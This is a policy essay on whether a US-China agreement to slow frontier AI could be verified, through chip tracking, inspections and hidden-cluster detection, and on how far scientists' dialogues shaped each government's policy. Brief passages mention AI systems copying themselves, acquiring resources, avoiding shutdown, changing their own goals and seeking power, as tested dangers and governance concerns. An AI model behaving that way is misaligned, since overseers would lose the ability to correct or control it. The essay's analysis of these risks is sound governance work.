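By every estimate, America's lead over China is too short for the years of safety work that many researchers want, so they would get those years only if China slowed down too. People who prioritize staying ahead reply that an agreement to slow down would fail even if both presidents signed it.

Even signing an agreement would be difficult. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

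A disaster could change what both governments will accept, even if McGuire is right about 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which even the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate fairly quickly. If governments decide they want an agreement on AI, they will need ways to check that each side is keeping it.

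### Would Beijing cheat?

Leopold Aschenbrenner objects to an early deal because he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive, so one secret project could undo the deal. Others point to Beijing's record. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now thinks its earlier deals on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. That is a reason to bargain carefully but weak evidence that China would break an AI agreement, because a deal can disadvantage one country even if the other keeps it.

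The best reply is that negotiators can assume from the start that both sides will try to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine governments that would spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, and want to make evasion so slow that it isn't worth attempting. For example, a forbidden training run might be made to take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take more than 25 years.

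In the late 1980s the Soviet Union largely kept one arms control treaty while secretly breaking another. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, it and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each told the other how many it had and where they were, and inspectors counted them and watched their destruction. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors also monitored a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk until 2001. They could scan containers leaving the factory because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one.

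The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

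The same government behaved so differently partly because inspectors could have caught it cheating on missiles. Biology was much harder to inspect, since a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. In AI, a data centre with 100,000 chips is expensive and conspicuous, like a missile factory, but a researcher testing a better algorithm on a few chips leaves about as little trace as a microbiologist with a fermenter.

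Even the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had provided for inspections, didn't last. Years after the inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Counting chips instead of software

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that either side could verify a moratorium. Inspectors can count missiles, but a trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy and hide.

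Supporters of verification answer that inspectors can count chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and Baker and colleagues propose that each government account for all computing on that scale. Inspectors would check that a country had declared all such computing and that what it declared had followed the rules.

Each government would first declare which of its data centres contain AI chips, how many chips each one has and who owns them, and would update the declaration whenever chips moved. A false entry would be a violation in itself, even if inspectors couldn't prove what the missing chips had been used for.

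Next, inspectors would have to confirm where the chips were. They could visit a declared site, check the serial numbers of a random sample and leave cameras to make sure nobody took chips away. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically possible now, though each government would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

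Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

Site visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly fooled an inspection by filling the space with dummy servers, which bore the manufacturer's labels and copied serial numbers, and by having one of them pose as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's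 credentials against a list they received in advance and to make sure the equipment runs. They also suggest asking an owner, at short notice, to send back particular chips, which would be hard for someone who had smuggled them abroad.

Another method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If an owner claimed that a chip was in Singapore when it was really in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the chip would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

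The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and a thief who extracted the key could use another device in Singapore to impersonate the chip. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could introduce such checks in about a year. Scher and Thiergart, who must account for the most capable intelligence agencies as well as smugglers, doubted that existing chips were secure enough and expected better ones to take at least two years.

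### How inspectors could check a training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours to use each day. Its operator would declare how it had used them, and inspectors would try to confirm that the declared work had happened and that too few hours were left over for a forbidden training run.

The two governments could check a data centre's declared work by repeating small, randomly chosen parts of it in a computing cluster they both trusted. If the results matched, the operator had probably told the truth about that work. Power meters could show whether the data centre had done more work than the operator declared, and devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchanged. Baker and colleagues also want whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence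 work, so that a cheat would have to deceive people as well as evade the monitoring equipment.

A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering customers' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A company could use each group to serve customers but couldn't efficiently combine the groups for a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the company's code.

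Much of the equipment for verifying an agreement doesn't exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work in this setting. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so the methods available soonest are also the most intrusive. A government would have to let its rival's inspectors near its most valuable computers, and would reasonably fear that some of them were there to steal its models.

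### What would escape

Satellites are good at finding big data centres but not small ones. A site with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks strange on such a small building. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that classifies satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

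One estimate is that a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if a government tried to hide it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The lower figure depends on a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be better at detecting such sites.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with limits of 10^25 and 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100.

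| Hidden chips | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A country could therefore break MIRI's limit in a month with a site that satellites would probably miss. Inspectors would have to rely on tracking chips, so MIRI's draft would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s. The highest limit is much easier to enforce, because only a very large hidden site could reach it within a few years, but it would let companies train far more powerful models. A country might also train one model across several small sites, which would weaken any limit.

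The objection about software therefore still partly holds. Inspectors could probably make it very hard to train a frontier model in secret, at least while training needs tens of thousands of chips. But they couldn't stop someone from running a stolen model on a few chips, which is why Baker and colleagues limit their methods mainly to large-scale computing.

### Better algorithms and other countries

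Dario Amodei doubts that anyone could make authoritarian countries stop developing AI. Even if China agreed, a third country might not. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the Soviet successor states. China built up a large force of the kind of missiles the treaty banned, and the first Trump administration gave this as one of its reasons for withdrawing.

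Other countries all depend on the same few chip suppliers. If the United States and China agreed, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands cooperated, a country that stayed outside the agreement would have great difficulty getting enough new chips to build frontier AI. The chips it already had would still be a danger. About three-quarters of the chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a particular company belong to owners outside China, so a search confined to China would miss most of them.

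Algorithmic progress is harder to deal with, because it lets developers train more powerful models without exceeding the limit. Regulators could respond by cutting a limit of 10^24 operations to 10^23, but 1,000 hidden chips would reach the lower limit in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail.

MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces better algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how inspectors could verify such a restriction. He cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from research that needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

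Scher is more hopeful about monitoring researchers. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many matter. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance frontier AI would eventually need more chips. Governments could interview researchers, place inspectors inside AI companies, and pay people to report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 for reporting financial crimes. A Chinese researcher would risk far more by coming forward than an American banker would, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

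Scher estimates that a ban would reduce frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, improvements that would have taken a year would take at least ten years. A ban could therefore make an agreement last much longer, though not permanently.

Automated research could make violations of an agreement harder to detect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people. The Soviet biological weapons programme needed tens of thousands of employees, and one who defected revealed its scale. A secret laboratory staffed mainly by AI would have far fewer people who could expose it. Governments that want to restrict AI research would probably find it easier to start while humans still do most of the work.

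### What Beijing wants from talks

Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva, says Washington should go into AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". People at the Geneva talks say the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly changed the subject to export controls. The Los Angeles Times warns that talks could follow a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind.

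Talks with China have loosened controls before. In September 2025 the US government extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. Two months later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The wish for a friendly summit can also make a president hesitate. Asked in November 2026 about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of press reports.

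But the 2025 trade talks weren't about AI safety, and Washington still imposed new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. American negotiators can discuss accidents and tests without offering chips, and if they do offer chips, they can ask for inspections in return. It is ordinary bargaining for China to ask for something in exchange. The objection applies mainly to a deal in which Washington would give up controls and receive only promises.

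Remler also doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claims. On this view, Chinese warnings about losing control are equally untrustworthy, since they make China look responsible without committing it to anything. The agreement that Biden and Xi reached in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, is open to the same criticism, because it required no visible concession from either leader and neither country can check whether the other's military is complying.

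This is a good reason not to rely on statements, including American ones. They can still be useful, because a government can use an easy promise to find out whether the other side is willing to discuss a harder one. Sullivan called the nuclear agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a more demanding step would require each government to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. If Beijing told Washington about an embarrassing failure at Alibaba or DeepSeek, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than another speech. Washington would have to be equally willing to report failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

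### Would a pause give away the lead?

VOA reports that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China. He would presumably see an agreement to pause as a gift to China, which is behind.

A pause by the United States alone would use up its lead, but if both countries paused, a seven-month lead could still be about seven months when they resumed. The American advantage in computing power would also help if the agreement collapsed, because American companies could resume on a larger scale than Chinese ones.

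Even if both countries paused training, the American lead might shrink through theft and distillation, and China would have time to improve its chip factories. If the United States began the pause with ten times as many chips as China, and China then tripled its stock while the American stock doubled, the advantage would fall to less than seven to one. Negotiators would therefore have to limit chips as well as training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would cap chip production.

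China's leaders have the opposite fear, that a pause would freeze them in second place. An agreement couldn't both give away the American lead and make it permanent, though Trump and China's leaders could both be unhappy with it. Preserving the lead would answer Trump's objection but strengthen China's. As Peter Salib argues, Beijing won't accept a deal that keeps it second for ever, so the United States would probably have to offer it something else.

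### Export controls as leverage or obstacle

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China. Some people think the US controls on them give Washington bargaining power, while others think the controls are why Beijing won't bargain. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries.

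A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. The limit is about 750 H100s per company, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed in the table, 750 H100s would reach MIRI's training limit in about 39 days. Suppliers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Recipients based in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

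The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. A data centre in Malaysia may need American permission if it starts renting enough of its existing chips to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Governments would have to ask much the same questions under an AI agreement.

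China objected the next day. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Bloomberg suggested the dispute might affect the two countries' first dialogue on AI safety (carried by The Straits Times as *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

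Yet Xi didn't cancel his meeting with Trump. The two men embraced briefly in Shenzhen, and Xi spoke of managing differences (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This suggests that new controls don't automatically end talks. But both leaders had a trade truce to protect, due to expire in January, and continuing to talk is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

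People who see the export controls on chips as leverage can argue that the controls give China a reason to make an agreement, but this works only if the United States is willing to relax them. Amodei wants to keep the controls while coordinating with China on safety. He may have good reasons for both, but the United States can't offer China chips in return for an agreement if it has already ruled out selling them.

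Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics. This may also be weakening the leverage, because Chinese officials who expect to get the chips by waiting have less reason to accept limits in exchange for getting them sooner.

The Geneva talks support the other view, that controls make agreement harder. Chinese officials who believe that Washington restricts chips to hold China back will probably see limits on training as another attempt to do so. Removing the controls might not change their minds, and it would help China train larger models before any agreement was in place.

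A deal might avoid some of this by replacing bans with inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could check how foreign customers used its chips, it could sell more of them and still protect its security. The November rule leaves room for this, because officials will decide licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). For example, they could let a Chinese company rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia if independent auditors confirmed it wasn't using them for a forbidden training run. The company would get computing power, and both governments would learn whether the methods worked. Avellar and Grunewald also see export enforcement as a way to test verification before an international agreement needs it.

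Beijing would have a fair complaint if auditors examined only Chinese customers. Washington could make the arrangement look less like a trap by opening some American training runs to the same checks. It would also have to give the auditors money and staff. The Commerce Department's export bureau already struggles to enforce its rules, and even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 wouldn't fully solve the problem, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

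The United States may not be able to make this kind of offer for long. Amodei expects China to make its own advanced chips eventually, and the controls give it a strong reason to hurry. Once Chinese factories can supply most of what Chinese companies need, American chips will be much less useful in bargaining. Inspectors would then need access to those factories as well as to TSMC's.

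## Whether scientists' dialogues have moved state policy

Scientists have spent three years trying to persuade Washington and Beijing that they need rules such as chip inspections in data centres, which require a government's permission. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, says governments have drawn on the scientists' statements when making policy. He may know, because participants have met some of the officials concerned, but he is also praising his own project.

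### How to recognise influence

Zhang's claim would be convincing if the scientists could reach policymakers, usually because they advise the government themselves; if official documents adopted their proposals, preferably in the same unusual wording; if those documents appeared after the dialogues; and if officials said the scientists had persuaded them.

Shared wording is poor evidence that the dialogues influenced a policy if everybody in the field uses the same words. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the dialogues influenced a new Chinese safety standard, and then finds self-replicating AI on its list of dangers. If the drafters would have listed it 90% of the time with the scientists' influence and 60% of the time without it, the chance of influence rises only from 50% to 60%. If they would have listed it just 10% of the time without the scientists, the chance rises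 to 90%.

Dates are more useful for ruling out influence than for confirming it, because a government can't have learned an idea from a 2023 dialogue if it had already published that idea in 2021. The best evidence would be testimony from officials, but Chinese officials rarely describe how they reached a decision, and politicians everywhere prefer to credit themselves.

### The scientists who advise Beijing

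Several Chinese participants have the access to officials needed to influence policy. Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing red lines, became chairman of the government's expert committee on AI governance in 2019, and Zeng Yi joined the same committee. Fu Ying has worked in the foreign ministry. Xi Jinping wrote to Andrew Yao in June 2024 to praise his teaching and research.

In February 2025, Fu, Yao and Xue helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which deals with foreign AI safety institutes on China's behalf. The association can't regulate companies, but Beijing is unlikely to let people it distrusts represent the country.

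This access makes influence possible, but it also complicates the test. A scientist who advises the Chinese government may sign only what officials will tolerate. The dialogues' statements could then resemble Chinese policy because that policy limited what the scientists could sign.

Xue and Zeng were also advising the government years before the first dialogue. They might have given the same advice even if they had never met Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell. The dialogues probably gave them more arguments and more prestige, but it is hard to say how much difference that made.

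### What Beijing wrote, and when

The table lists five Chinese documents that deal with human control of AI. The first dialogue took place in October 2023 and the second, which produced the red lines, in March 2024.

| Date | Document | Provision on human control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the expert committee | People may stop an AI system at any time, and AI must always stay under human control |
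| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI must always stay under human control |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and seek power |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Countries should test AI for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework, second edition | Preventing loss of control becomes one of the guiding principles |

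Xi can't have taken the wording of his Shenzhen call for AI to stay under human control from the scientists' dialogues, though it sounds like theirs. His government's advisers used almost the same words two years before the first dialogue, and Xi announced his own initiative before that dialogue's statement appeared.

The 2024 framework is much better evidence, because both its timing and its content fit Zhang's claim. A national standards committee published it six months after the Beijing dialogue, and its list of future dangers includes self-replication and the pursuit of power, which are also in the first two red lines. Elsewhere the committee covered automated cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, which were also among the scientists' concerns.

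But the committee could have found these ideas elsewhere. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the results of tests of whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. People in Beijing could have read about these dangers a year before the red lines existed. The committee also described these dangers as things that might happen one day and didn't forbid any of them. Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework.

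The Global AI Governance Action Plan shows less of the scientists' influence, at least in its wording. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai in the same week as the fourth dialogue, so its drafters must have written most of it beforehand. They could have drawn on the earlier dialogues, and its measures on testing and information-sharing resemble what the signatories in Venice had asked for. But the plan contains no red lines, and much of it concerns data, infrastructure and help for developing countries.

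The second edition of the framework followed two months later and gave loss of control a more prominent place. By then Chinese laboratories were publishing their own research on the subject, so the committee had more sources to choose from.

The party leadership has also become more interested in AI safety. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise it, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI needed risk monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. The Venice signatories had proposed early-warning thresholds seven months earlier. But Chinese officials also want early warnings of floods, epidemics and bank failures, so the idea need not have come from the signatories.

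China's binding rules have changed less. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for monitoring AI risks but doesn't adopt the scientists' red lines. Other recent rules, such as the duty to label AI-generated images and text, mostly concern content. If the dialogues have influenced Beijing, they have probably affected the dangers experts list in voluntary guidance more than what the law forbids.

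### Washington's weaker connection

American politicians have also listened to scientists who took part in the dialogues, but not because of the dialogues. Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, three months before the first meeting. Bengio later became chairman of the International AI Safety Report, for which about 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts. That role gives him a way to reach both governments, but they might have listened to him anyway because he is one of the most cited computer scientists alive.

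At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report their largest training runs. At almost the same time, the signatories of the first dialogue's statement asked governments to register powerful models. Officials had already spent months on the order, so its resemblance to the statement is either a coincidence or the result of advice that both groups had heard earlier.

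The connection has weakened further under President Trump. Trade and finance officials run the talks with China, and the AI experts with the best access to the White House have tended to come from industry. American participants in the dialogues can write articles and testify to Congress, but they have no equivalent of Xue's committee.

Unofficial American visitors may get a better hearing in Beijing. Minh Phương (2026) reports in *Trung Quốc* that on 13 November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi met the American participants in a bilateral political dialogue and urged the two countries to cooperate more on science and AI. A minister risks little by being friendly to visitors who already favour talking to China. Even so, no serving American secretary of state appears to have given the scientists' dialogues a similar reception.

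*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes former American officials' argument that safety talks would show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Because this argument treats the talks as a way to gather intelligence, it may persuade a suspicious White House more easily than an appeal to humanity's common interest.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

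The two governments began their own talks on AI before either had accepted the scientists' case. Biden and Xi discussed an emergency channel at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, and Xi seemed serious about it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024.

The Geneva talks suggest that the dialogues had not yet changed the Chinese government's view. Prominent Chinese scientists and a former vice foreign minister had signed the red lines only two months earlier, yet the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed the danger of runaway AI.

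Diplomats led the delegation, and the standards committee that wrote the framework belongs to another part of the Chinese state, so the scientists might have persuaded the diplomats or the committee without persuading both. But in May 2026 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still thought Chinese officials saw much of the American talk about loss of control as "a bit abstract".

Six months later, in Peru, the two countries made a narrower agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted this policy for its own forces in 2022, so Beijing was the side that had to be persuaded to make a joint statement. None of the scientists' five red lines covers nuclear command.

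A different set of unofficial talks is more likely to have had an influence. Starting in 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University brought together former officials and military experts to discuss AI and national security, with Fu Ying among the Chinese participants. They had discussed military AI for five years by the time the presidents met in Peru. That was long enough for an idea to reach both governments, though neither has said that this is what happened.

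The incoming Trump team showed little interest in Sullivan's advice to continue the talks, and eighteen months passed before the two governments agreed to try again.

In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this the following week. Bessent's stated aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, and he didn't mention AI that escaped from its developers.

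The dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed tariffs in New York. The official report of their meeting, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries' lead negotiators, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. American officials apparently didn't count it, because they described the talks planned for November as the first.

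The two governments agreed in Washington that week on the incident channel and on speeding up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials had announced plans for the channel before the presidents met, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), and the summit itself produced no formal AI agreement.

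The channel covers much less than the Chinese government says it wants. At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the channel looked like an American design, limited to safety and warnings, whereas China had long favoured a broader approach that included ethics. The spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Beijing seems willing to accept a narrow arrangement with the United States while it argues for a wider one elsewhere.

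Unofficial participants had some part in the preparations for November, or at least in the publicity. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, interviewed leading participants in unofficial US–China dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. It also quoted someone close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the two sides would take up specific problems in November because they had run out of time in September.

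The account then listed three possible subjects, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments could agree on how to grade AI risks, including which kinds of behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. And they could bring other countries into the discussion.

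This is the closest the public record comes to showing unofficial talks influencing official ones. The scientists had asked for most of these things, and a state-linked outlet consulted people like them before the agenda was settled. But the outlet didn't say which ideas came from whom, and it isn't clear that the negotiators adopted its list.

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Venice signatories had wanted governments to require such tests, but Bessent offered only to exchange methods.

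Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". He thought competition wouldn't affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The official accounts don't confirm this. The Chinese account includes Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. The White House had not yet published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared. The table compares the evidence for this agreement with the evidence for the earlier ones.

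| Agreement | American confirmation | Chinese confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | White House statement | Foreign ministry statement |
| The governments will open an AI dialogue (May 2026) | Bessent | Foreign ministry |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | White House statement | Foreign ministry statement |
| Humans take part in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | Bessent | None specific to military decisions |

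Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An army needs to know whether "taking part" means that an officer chooses each target or merely approves a list. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When the reporters asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

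It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27, and three days before that date Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have announced afterwards that the meeting happened or what it achieved. They could have met privately, but an unreported meeting can't reassure people who weren't there.

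The presidents' next chance to discuss AI was the G20 summit in Miami, where reporters expected them to meet in mid-December. Reuters expected tariffs and the trade truce to be on the agenda and didn't mention AI.

### Both governments reject a slowdown

None of these agreements would slow AI development. In September both presidents rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow it, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

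Trump was blunter in Shenzhen, where he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good", though it had some bad elements that needed watching, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Interfax-Ukraine reported that he also promised not to let such regulation happen. By Bessent's account, Trump made an agreement about military AI at the same summit. He presumably sees a private understanding between two presidents as different from global regulation, which may be why the agreement has no text or inspectors.

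Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown more politely. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace rather than powerful people with their own interests. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* summarises the discussion.

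Xue Lan, who chaired it, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. He wanted closer attention to how models behave, but thought development could continue. An American safety researcher who made the same claim about self-improvement would probably call for a slowdown.

Gao's position doesn't contradict the dialogues, because the scientists have never called for a general slowdown in their statements. They ask for tests, limits on particular abilities, and delays for models that fail. Gao's exception for systems that change their own goals is also close to one of the scientists' red lines. The people Beijing has disappointed want a moratorium, and they would have been disappointed even if every Chinese official had agreed with all five statements.

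### The model that alarmed both capitals

A simpler explanation for Washington's return to talks is that Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public, had alarmed both governments by the spring of 2026. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that this alarm had prompted the quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing.

Mythos is a far better explanation for the talks than the dialogues are. The talks came weeks after it appeared, whereas Washington had ignored the scientists' red lines for two years. Officials named Mythos as a cause. Sullivan, who had watched the Trump team turn down his advice, said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". Bessent's first aim was to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists, which is what one would expect from a government frightened by a cyberweapon.

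A thaw in relations probably helped too. The presidents were already planning to meet, and both needed something to announce besides tariffs. But they had met in October 2025 without starting an AI dialogue, so the thaw is probably not the whole explanation.

Mythos also makes it harder to tell whether the latest dialogue influenced policy. The scientists met in London that April and warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and a month later the two presidents agreed to talk about much the same danger. But both groups were watching the same technology. Mythos could have alarmed each of them separately, in which case their statements would look alike even if no official had heard of the London meeting.

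Fear of the model can explain why Washington wanted to talk, but not why it chose an alert channel. It could instead have tightened its own computer security, threatened China, or done nothing. Biden and Xi had discussed the idea of such a channel in 2023, and it had circulated among unofficial experts in both countries. Scientists and former officials may therefore have kept a workable proposal ready until politicians wanted one. That would be a smaller achievement than changing a government's mind, though it could still matter a great deal in a crisis.

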